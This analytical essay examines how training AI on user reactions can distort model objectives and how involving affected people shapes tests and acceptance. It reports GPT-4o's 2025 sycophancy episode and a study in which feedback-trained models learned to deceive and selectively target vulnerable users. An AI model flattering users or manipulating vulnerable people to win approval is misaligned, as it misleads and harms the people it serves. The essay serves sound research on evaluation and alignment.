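In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them inappropriately, so the model's behavior had moved away from the goal OpenAI had written down.

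The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, giving the model to some users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions.

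The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which are much the same reactions that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would therefore do well on the test.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

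We can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and neither post compares the update with a version trained without those ratings.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta ran a cleaner comparison on its own chatbot, whose users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

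In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Unlike the onion experiment, this test measured the response (R). It shows that users' reactions can change a model when everything else stays the same.

The most visible change was a bubblier tone. People often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly, and under strong optimization the model started adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Its helpfulness and safety scores fell. The heart predictor also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to them. Han and colleagues considered the version with the smaller weight a reasonable balance.

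About one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28% increase raises the rate to roughly 1.3 in 1,000. The hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or doing personal writing. Someone who gets the right answer about a tax form probably leaves without giving a heart.

Meta chose heart reactions partly because they correlated with return visits. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. The correlation doesn't show that training for hearts brings people back, or that coming back is good for them.

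### Why selecting on reactions goes wrong

Users' reactions are correlated with benefit, but selecting strongly for good reactions also increases everything else that produces them. Suppose people's liking for an answer equals its usefulness plus its flattery, both standardized and uncorrelated. Keeping the best-liked 5% of answers raises average liking by 2.06 standard deviations, and average usefulness and flattery by about 1.46 each (2.06/√2). If flattery does as much harm as usefulness does good, the best-liked answers leave people no better off than average ones.

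Further training could make this worse. It is hard to make a model much better at tax law but easy to make it more complimentary, so flattery may keep rising after usefulness has stopped improving. The developer could detect this by calculating implied weights, but only after measuring flattery separately.

Traits can also be linked inside the model, so that training for one changes another. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

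A model trained on users' reactions can also learn whatever behavior gets a good reaction. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average satisfaction score could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such targeting can develop, but not how often it does in real products.

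### What people approve of and later regret

Some evidence from real users points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

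Approval was well below average when there were signs that people had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if people have found out by then what went wrong.

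These ratings covered whole conversations, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, favored potentially harmful answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts barely changed the share of such answers, so it neither strongly favored them nor screened them out.

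How much people favor agreement seems to depend on how developers collect the judgments. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader score how far answers in three datasets validated what the user had said:

| Dataset and judges | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
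|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment, paid annotators | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding comparisons where the two answers were equally agreeable, Chatbot Arena's users chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time and Community Alignment's annotators 52%. The difference between the two groups was much larger when the user had made an invalid moral claim and needed correcting. But the questions and answers also differed between the datasets, so we can't attribute the annotators' better judgment to the setting alone.

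Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training wouldn't remove all the flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from published datasets rather than ratings from a live product's users, so the result doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o. It does mean developers should measure flattery before adding user feedback as well as after.

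### What Twitter's ranking chose for people

Social media companies have used people's reactions to rank posts for years. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the algorithm showed people the tweets they said they wanted.

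In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations:

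| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The ranking was slightly better overall than ordering tweets by recency at giving people what they wanted, but it was worse for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

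The kind of reaction a system learns from also matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X in 2024. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to match their stated values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15).

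People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to argue, the ranking will show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. A repeat of the study again found a mismatch between replies and values for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

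A feed can give less weight to such reactions without becoming less pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the feed just as much. The researchers designed that ranking, so it is also an example of professionals improving on the objective that users' clicks had produced.

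### Getting a more considered judgment

A developer can see from a thumbs-down that something went wrong, but not what. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers kept diaries of occasions when a chatbot's help with their work didn't fit the situation, then discussed them in workshops. They reported different problems that a single button would have recorded as the same complaint. One had asked about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another got code fixes that the chatbot called "bulletproof" but that didn't work. Others found invented sources.

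The participants proposed separate controls for saying that the chatbot had misunderstood the question or that its answer was invalid. A developer could ask narrow questions like these after a small share of conversations. Timing matters too, because the person with the "bulletproof" code could judge it properly only after running it. Asking the next day whether the code ran, or whether someone was glad to have sent a message, would provide information that an instant reaction can't. Developers would get fewer of these answers than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes are harder to predict from a model's answers.

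Some dissatisfied users never complain to the developer. Several workshop participants saw using the chatbot less, or not at all, as a legitimate response. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found people who had noticed the flattery and restricted themselves to practical tasks. If such users stop having personal conversations with the chatbot, the ratings of those conversations will come increasingly from people who like its manner.

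Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, suggest working with groups that already have shared goals and ways of settling disagreements. Their definition of a community includes Wikipedia's editors but not ChatGPT's users. Such communities have written rules that a developer can read before asking anyone for help, and their members are affected by whatever the model does to their site.

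One of their hypothetical examples is a mental health forum with a tool that moderates posts by topic. The tool frustrates members because it can remove too much or too little. The members can't agree on which topics are harmful, but after discussion they agree to put a warning on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harm now. Counting votes to keep or remove each post wouldn't have produced that rule, because the warning wasn't one of the options.

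Zent and colleagues argue for this approach but don't test it. The Dutch Wikipedia project did something similar, though grading articles is a much narrower task than answering any question from anyone. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that active members may drown out quiet ones, that bad actors could corrupt the data, and that developers may find it hard to combine communities' norms in one general model. They also want communities to be able to refuse. In 2025, researchers ran an unauthorized experiment with AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit.

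### The case for watching what people do

Economists have often trusted people's choices over their survey answers, with some reason. Respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or predict their own behavior badly. In a mild example, the Ethiopian farmers named earliness as a priority, then largely ignored it when scoring wheat. Behavior can also reveal needs that people don't state. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question three different ways has shown that the first two answers failed, even if they never press a feedback button. Someone else may ask it about a debt they wouldn't mention in a survey.

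The Twitter study gives this argument some support. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's considered wishes can be one-sided too, and the researchers recommend combining them with engagement data. However, the pool of tweets was small and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

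Plant breeders also rely on behavior when they count how many farmers adopt a variety. But farmers who sow a variety again already know how it turned out, whereas giving a heart takes almost no effort and people usually do it before they know. Return visits are closer to adoption, but they can reflect dependence. Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted Claude compulsively, in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and asked it what to do before almost every action. If return visits were used to measure satisfaction, these people would rank among the chatbot's most satisfied users.

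## Letting affected people test the system

Affected people can also test a system before its release, without their judgments being used in training. The tests still influence the objective if they help determine which version is released. Suppose a developer builds four versions and releases the one with the highest test score. If scores are normally distributed, the winner's expected score is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Users' expected gain depends on how closely test scores correlate with how well the versions serve them. It is 0.82 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.21 at a correlation of 0.2.

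Tests also determine which failures developers notice, as OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test for GPT-4o showed. Once a company publishes its score on a test, its engineers have a reason to try to raise that score next time.

*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) shows this kind of selection in audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. The researchers used a simple prompt to have an AI model write narration for videos. When they added professional guidelines to the prompt, the narration covered more of what mattered but talked over other speech for an average of 59 seconds per video. They rewrote the prompt twice more and cut the overlap to 13 seconds, without retraining the model. If they had tested only content, the version with 59 seconds of overlap would have ranked above the final one, because it scored 0.79 for describing the important things and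 the final one scored 0.76. The researchers measured overlap because it was among the guidelines they had taken from a pilot study with blind and low-vision people.

### Describing what the user can't see

Sighted people usually judge image descriptions, though blind and low-vision people are the ones who depend on them. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, had 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rate the same 68 descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles. The two groups' ratings were significantly correlated on every question, but the blind and low-vision participants tended to prefer longer descriptions, while length made no difference to the sighted participants. Popular guidelines often recommend short descriptions, and a developer who consulted only sighted judges would have had no reason to question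 that advice.

Blind and sighted readers also disagree about what makes a chart description useful. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), 30 blind and 90 sighted readers ranked chart descriptions by usefulness. Both groups generally favored a middle level of detail, such as statistics and trends, but they disagreed sharply about the most basic content, such as axis labels, and about explanations that draw on outside knowledge.

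Neither study changed a system that writes descriptions, but Kreiss and colleagues adapted an automatic scoring method to account for the surrounding article. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) later retrained the same method to favor text that can replace an image over text that accompanies it, which brought its scores closer to blind people's judgments. A developer who uses the new scores to choose between versions of a description system may choose differently, but nobody has tested that.

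Sighted people and blind or low-vision people sometimes prefer the same descriptions. In *VideoA11y* (2025), an AI model wrote video descriptions by following professional guidelines. 150 sighted people rated these above descriptions by untrained human writers, and in a separate test, 40 blind or low-vision people chose the AI's version in 180 of 200 comparisons. The researchers then trained other models on the AI's descriptions. But untrained writers were a weak comparison, and only sighted people compared the AI with trained writers. They included seven professional describers, who preferred the AI's descriptions for 33 of 47 videos.

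*Mind The Gap* gave blind and low-vision people a harder comparison, between AI and professional narration. Seven people judged four videos each and preferred the professional version 15 times out of 28. Even if we treat the 28 choices as independent, the true rate of preference for the professional version could be from about 35% to 72%. The researchers had also used two rounds of rewriting to keep the AI from talking over people in the videos, but participants had no chance to notice this fault because the video player cut off the narration whenever speech began.

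A more basic limitation is that blind judges can't check a description against the picture, so they judge its accuracy by whether it sounds plausible and consistent. *CANVAS* (2026) cites earlier research showing that blind users trust captions too much when the wording is confident. A panel of blind judges alone might therefore reward false details that are stated confidently, and sighted judges might approve an accurate description that a blind person can't use. For this reason, *SweeperBot* (2025), a study of a tool that describes 3D models, used 30 sighted evaluators to assess quality and asked blind users about their experience separately.

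Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Sightation Counts*, divided the work in a similar way and then trained a model. Thirty sighted people compared and rated AI-written descriptions of about 1,000 school science diagrams, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the results. Blind and low-vision teachers then rated the descriptions for usefulness, which rose by an average of 1.67 standard deviations. Affected people measured this response (R), but it came from other people's ratings. Sighted people's ratings can evidently produce a large improvement. Kang and colleagues did not train a second model on blind teachers' own ratings, so they could not tell whether those would have produced a different or better model.

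Using stand-ins for affected users is harder to defend when the question is how something feels. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind or low-vision people assessed walking directions, partly by how much fear they would feel when following them. The directions did well on fear, but the six wanted a short overview followed by details, with distances in meters or steps instead of vague warnings about cars. The researchers then hired 25 sighted people to score directions on a larger scale. Since sighted people couldn't judge a blind person's fear, the researchers replaced that question with visual checks for hazards and invented details. An AI model scored the examples used to train the final automatic judge. The scoring still reflected the six people's wish for a clear format but no longer included fear.

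*A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports that even evaluations with actual blind or low-vision users are rare.

### Who notices ableism

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist social media comments and 25 others. Then 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten of them on a ten-point scale. These are the averages:

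| Comments and rating | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ableist comments, toxicity | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableist comments, ableism | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Other comments, toxicity | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Other comments, ableism | 2.23 | 2.25 |

The groups nearly agreed about the other comments, so the disabled raters weren't harsher about everything. But the researchers had found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts that called out ableism. Comments that have already offended some disabled people will probably offend others too, so the gap might be smaller in a random sample of remarks about disability.

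The AI systems that platforms might use as judges were further off. Three commercial toxicity filters gave the ableist comments average scores of about 4 or less. Language models came closer but made mistakes in both directions. Google's Gemini gave 2.6 for toxicity to "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see", which disabled raters scored at 8.4. Anthropic's Claude gave 6.6 for ableism to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, which disabled raters scored at 1.33. A platform that relied on either model could leave up insults or take down posts by the people it meant to protect. (Newer models have replaced all of these, and Phutane and colleagues didn't retrain any of them.)

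Disabled people helped decide what counts as harm in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026). More than 100 took part in workshops at Microsoft, and disabled contributors could in effect veto any category of harm they didn't find meaningful. The resulting test has 175 prompts, many of them ordinary questions. One is about how a blind person can cook an egg, and a harmful answer tells the person to touch the hot pan. Annotators with experience of disability judged 525 answers from three models. After a further judge settled the disputes, 23.6% of the answers counted as harmful. Two automated filters, built mainly to detect hate and overt abuse, flagged only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers.

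The paper also concludes that people with lived experience catch subtle harms that people with other expertise miss. Part of the evidence is that the judge who settled the disputes, an expert in provoking bad behavior from AI systems who had no lived experience of disability, flagged fewer of these harms than the annotators did. Two annotators judged each answer and disagreed on 143, so exactly half of their labels on those answers were "harmful". The expert called 57 of the 143 (40%) harmful. This evidence is thin, because one person's slightly higher threshold could explain the difference.

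The annotators also often disagreed, especially about pity, where their agreement was barely better than chance. Each gave the highest severity ratings to prompts close to their own disability. With only four annotators, replacing one could noticeably change the results.

### Patients, experts and AI judges

Many health tests for AI use questions from medical exams. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, built one from questions people in India might ask. They interviewed five civil-society organizations that work on health, then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions on the topics that came up. Twenty-three native speakers, including most of the writers, rated three models' answers to 810 questions. Two AI models also judged the answers.

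The community raters preferred Alibaba's Qwen3 overall, while OpenAI's GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M, an Indian model, highest. All the judges put Meta's Llama 3.1 last. On individual answers, the AI judges' scores correlated with people's at only about 0.13, compared with about 0.40 between the two AI judges. Some of this may be due to the scale, because the AI judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with others. But a developer using GPT-4o to choose among these models would still have released Sarvam-M instead of Qwen3. Hamna and colleagues compared existing models and didn't change any.

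The community raters could judge whether an answer was clear and whether they could act on it, but they couldn't reliably judge whether it was medically correct. On correctness, they rated only whether the information seemed trustworthy, and there were no reference answers from doctors. A physician can spot a dangerous dose that a patient would accept, but a physician writing test questions might not think of the patient whose gynecologist tells her mother everything, or the family whose grandmother and hospital give conflicting advice on breastfeeding.

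The organizations' staff have a third kind of knowledge. They know which questions keep coming up, because they hear from many patients and most of the organizations had already run chatbots. But they see only the problems that people bring to them, and each organization has its own priorities. A test written by physicians or charities may be excellent, but it is still written by experts. Developers who describe such a test as participation should say which affected people checked it and what those people changed.

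The paid writers were not typical patients either. They were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Their questions about caring for elderly relatives came from the relatives' children and grandchildren. A 70-year-old who has never used a chatbot might ask different questions, or not understand an answer that the raters found clear.

### The power to stop a system

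A developer can weigh a bad result on one test against good results on others. People who can stop a system have more influence, because no test score can outweigh their refusal. The disabled contributors to DisaBench could veto what went into the test, but not the release of any model.

Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organizations abandon AI systems in *To Build or Not to Build?*, using a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. They found 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned a system. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of these decisions (48 in the paper's text, 45 in its table). Objections can evidently help to end a system, although the 91 cases are less than 5% of the database.

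"Stakeholders" here includes civil rights groups, think tanks and journalists as well as angry users. Their objections were also rarely the only factor. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases and legal ones in 37 or 38, so we can't tell how many organizations would have stopped because of affected people's complaints alone. Public explanations don't always reveal the reason either. Critics said Stanford's Alpaca language model spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

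Because a database of public controversies is bound to contain many objections, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organization should have abandoned. Development problems, such as poor data or performance, were a factor in 14 of these 17 projects, and stakeholder feedback was a factor in eight. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all, so there may have been no formal way to consider even a clear objection.

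Shutdowns are also often temporary or partial. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh left such cases out of their 91 because the systems stayed in use. But HireVue's change is more informative about what a system optimizes than a complete shutdown, because the software was still used to select applicants, without analyzing their faces.

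### Why a good test may change little

In the incident database, 85% of the abandonments came after the system was already in use. By then a developer has spent the money and may have customers who depend on the product, so it will prefer repairs that leave the design alone. Rewriting a prompt to stop a narrator from interrupting is cheap, but there may be no cheap repair if testers object to a system's purpose or the data behind it.

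Testing earlier is difficult for a general-purpose model, because nobody yet knows all its uses or whom they will affect. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this limits how far affected communities can shape such a model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". They propose involving people both in particular applications and in a middle layer of tools and rules shared across one field, such as clinical care or journalism. Patients could then help write tests for all medical chatbots before any hospital had bought one. However, the company that supplies the underlying model might never see the results.

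Small panels can miss a problem. If a fault affects one user in 20, a randomly chosen panel of seven has a 70% chance of including no one affected (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). With 60 people, the chance falls to about 5%. Small panels can still reveal what users want, such as walking directions that give distances in meters or steps, but seven satisfied testers aren't enough evidence that a system is safe for everyone like them.

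Most of these tests also judged single answers or short clips. The blind participants in *VideoA11y* heard each narration once, so they could notice that it was vague but not learn how often such narration is wrong. One DisaBench prompt comes from someone who feels unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A single list may seem merely unhelpful, but a new one every morning could make the fear much worse. As with barley, the setting in which people judge may matter as much as who they are, so some testing should take place at home over several weeks.

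Finally, a test loses value when developers train for it. *VideoA11y* trained models on its AI-written descriptions and scored them against other descriptions from the same collection. The trained models did best, but they had learned the style that the scoring rewarded, and no blind person judged their output. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic language tests, warns that models can exploit quirks of bad translation or test questions that have leaked into their training data. It recommends having native speakers write and check the material, which improves the test but doesn't stop the new questions from leaking. Affected people could write some of the questions after the developer has finished the model and keep them private until the model has answered.

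## Telling a changed objective from a more accepted one

A chatbot may become more popular after its developer consults users, even if their input doesn't change the chatbot. Experiments on village projects, shop displays and citizens' panels give some idea of how much participation alone can raise acceptance.

### More satisfaction with much the same choice

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for development money. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by its women, such as a road or a water supply. All the villages listed their options in the same way. Olken then randomly assigned some to choose at meetings, which officials and neighborhood representatives dominated, and others to hold a vote. All adults could vote on the general project, and all women on the women's project.

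Voting barely changed the kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 61% of choices at meetings and 59% of choices by vote. But across both projects, voting raised by 21 percentage points the share of villagers who said the choice matched their wishes. It raised overall satisfaction with the program by 13 points, and the share who planned to contribute labor rose from 70% to 84%.

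Voting did affect where the projects would go; for example, women's projects moved toward poorer parts of the village. Olken therefore controlled for each project's type and location, and for whether it was what the respondent had wanted. With these controls, voting's effect on how well the choice matched people's wishes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.059 to 0.045, so most of the effect seems to come from the voting itself.

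Bigger changes in which projects were chosen did not bring bigger gains in satisfaction. Voting altered the women's projects more than the general ones, but it raised women's ratings of the women's projects by only 0.071, compared with 0.104 for the general projects on the same scale. Men, who had no vote on the women's projects, rated them hardly any higher (0.010). All these ratings were of unbuilt proposals, many of which would never get funding.

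People who took no part can respond similarly. *The value of marketing crowdsourced new products as such* (2017) describes two experiments in which some stores labeled a product as based on customers' ideas and others sold the same product without that label. The label raised sales by up to 20%. According to a Rotterdam School of Management article (2017) by one of the researchers, the stores belonged to the Japanese retailer Muji, and one experiment involved food and the other electronics. Customers' ideas can't explain the extra sales, because both groups of stores sold the same product.

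Muji's customers may also have improved its products. According to the same article, furniture based on customers' ideas earned about five times as much revenue per product as furniture from Muji's designers. But customers submitted at least 400 ideas to each competition, compared with the designers' ten. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 400 would be about 3.0 standard deviations above average and the best of ten about 1.5. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more ideas to choose from.

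Reassuring messages don't always work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government AI projects or support for them. Existing trust and privacy concerns were better predictors. A label about customers' ideas is more specific, which may be why it had more effect.

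### Accepting a decision you oppose

Acceptance matters most among people who didn't get what they wanted. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers, who all saw decisions that went against their stated preferences on topics such as the minimum wage. The experiment randomly varied whether people talked to an AI interviewer about their own experiences and whether they explored a display with recordings of other participants' experiences. The display increased trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate, although it gave nobody any extra influence over them. It didn't consistently make people more willing to engage with one another.

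Ignoring people's advice can undo this benefit. In *Scaling Up?*, an Irish experiment with 1,309 people, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) described invented political decisions, some made after a panel of randomly selected citizens had given advice. The final decision always went against the respondent's own preference. Involving a panel made people see the process as fairer and accept the decision more readily, but mostly when the decision matched the panel's advice. Whether parliament or a referendum had overturned the advice made no difference.

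In the Irish experiment, the decision always went against the respondents, so a panel that was overruled had taken their side and a panel that got its way had sided against them. The experiment therefore can't fully separate respondents' anger that a panel was ignored from their frustration at losing despite its support.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) compared how 3,102 people in Belgium reacted to a government that consulted a citizens' panel about transport and one that decided without a panel. Compared with having no panel, support was higher if the government adopted all of the panel's advice and lower if it adopted none.

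Governments often adopt only part of a panel's advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a review of 55 panels in which about four in ten had all their recommendations carried out, five in ten had some, and one in ten had none. France's citizens' convention on climate did worse, with the government rejecting 53% of its proposals and weakening or otherwise modifying another 37%, according to Germann and colleagues.

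### What acceptance is worth

There is a good case for seeking legitimacy even when it leaves the product unchanged. Any rule for combining conflicting ratings will leave some people with answers they didn't want. Germann and colleagues point out that using punishments or rewards to make people comply with unwanted rules is costly and morally questionable. People who think a process was fair may instead feel obliged to accept the result. Acceptance can also have practical benefits, such as the extra labor villagers promised in Indonesia, or more farmers planting a good variety.

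Others defend participation on the principle that affected people ought to have a say, a view that Delgado, Yang and colleagues describe in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). On that view, a vote is worthwhile even if it confirms the developer's plan.

Critics object to developers who claim credit for participation without giving people any influence. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, discuss "participation-washing", or presenting superficial involvement as meaningful. They argue that for participation to be meaningful, people must be informed, consent, and be able to shape the outcome. A user who understands a survey and gladly fills it in still cannot shape the outcome if the developer has already decided what to build.

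Follow-up studies to the Muji experiments found that the label worked because shoppers assumed that products based on customers' ideas would meet their needs better. That inference is sensible if the ideas shaped the product, but a company that collected the ideas and ignored them would be relying on shoppers' false belief to sell it.

The villagers in Olken's study weren't misled in this way, because their votes decided the projects. They mostly chose the same types of project that meetings did, but they could have chosen others. A developer can likewise be honest about participation that changed nothing, if users had a real chance to change something, but it shouldn't present their involvement as evidence that the product is better.

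Public backlash won't reliably make developers follow the advice they ask for. In Belgium, the researchers told people whether the government had followed the panel's advice, but a chatbot's users usually can't see whether the developer followed anyone's. A developer could therefore gain acceptance by consulting people and avoid the backlash for ignoring them.

### How often participants could affect the model

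Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research projects that used participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence how the model worked, such as which information it used, what it optimized or where it drew the line between two decisions. Eight projects involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose.

None of the projects let participants rule out using AI, partly because the researchers had searched for AI projects, and a community that rejected AI at the start would be unlikely to produce one. Still, most participants had little time to influence anything. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One practitioner said "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued this was better than nothing.

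Involvement in commercial development also tends to come late. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents with the experience of people who build AI systems. Of the 29 organizations behind the guidance, 26 recommended involving people to shift decision-making power. But only 11% of the 130 practitioners surveyed cited giving affected people agency as a reason for involving anyone. Although 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. The most common methods were testing prototypes and usability, usually after the product's purpose had been settled.

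Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten of the practitioners. None had set a system's objectives jointly with its users or other affected people, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The survey percentages are rough because most respondents came from a general research panel and reported their own AI experience. But in both the survey and the review of 80 projects, affected people seldom had a say in a system's objective, so a claim that they changed it needs specific evidence.

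### Recording the default and the requests

Before consulting users, the developer should write down what it would do without their input, because staff can't reliably reconstruct this once they have heard what users want. The record should include the current rules, the planned source of ratings and any changes already under discussion. The developer could give a dated copy to someone outside the company. If OpenAI had published such a record before its 2025 survey, outsiders could have checked which Model Spec edits it already intended to make.

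The developer should then log every request, what happened to it and why. Here is an invented log of 40 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Already in the default | 12 |
| Adopted in full | 10 |
| Adopted in a weaker form | 8 |
| Rejected | 10 |

The developer could truthfully announce that 30 of the 40 requests, or 75%, are reflected in the product, although 12 of those would have been reflected anyway. Of the 28 requests that called for a change, the developer adopted ten in full, or 36%. The count also gives every request equal weight, but ten small wording changes may matter less than one rejected request to stop the chatbot from handling complaints. Readers would therefore need to see the requests themselves.

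### Building a version without the input

The log can show that a rule changed because of users, but not that the model changed as a result. To show that, the developer needs a comparison version trained without users' input. It should follow the recorded default, and the developer should put the same amount of work into it. If users supplied 10,000 ratings, for example, the developer should collect another 10,000 from its usual raters. Otherwise the users' version might be better only because it had more data. If staff edited the users' rules, they should edit the default rules just as carefully.

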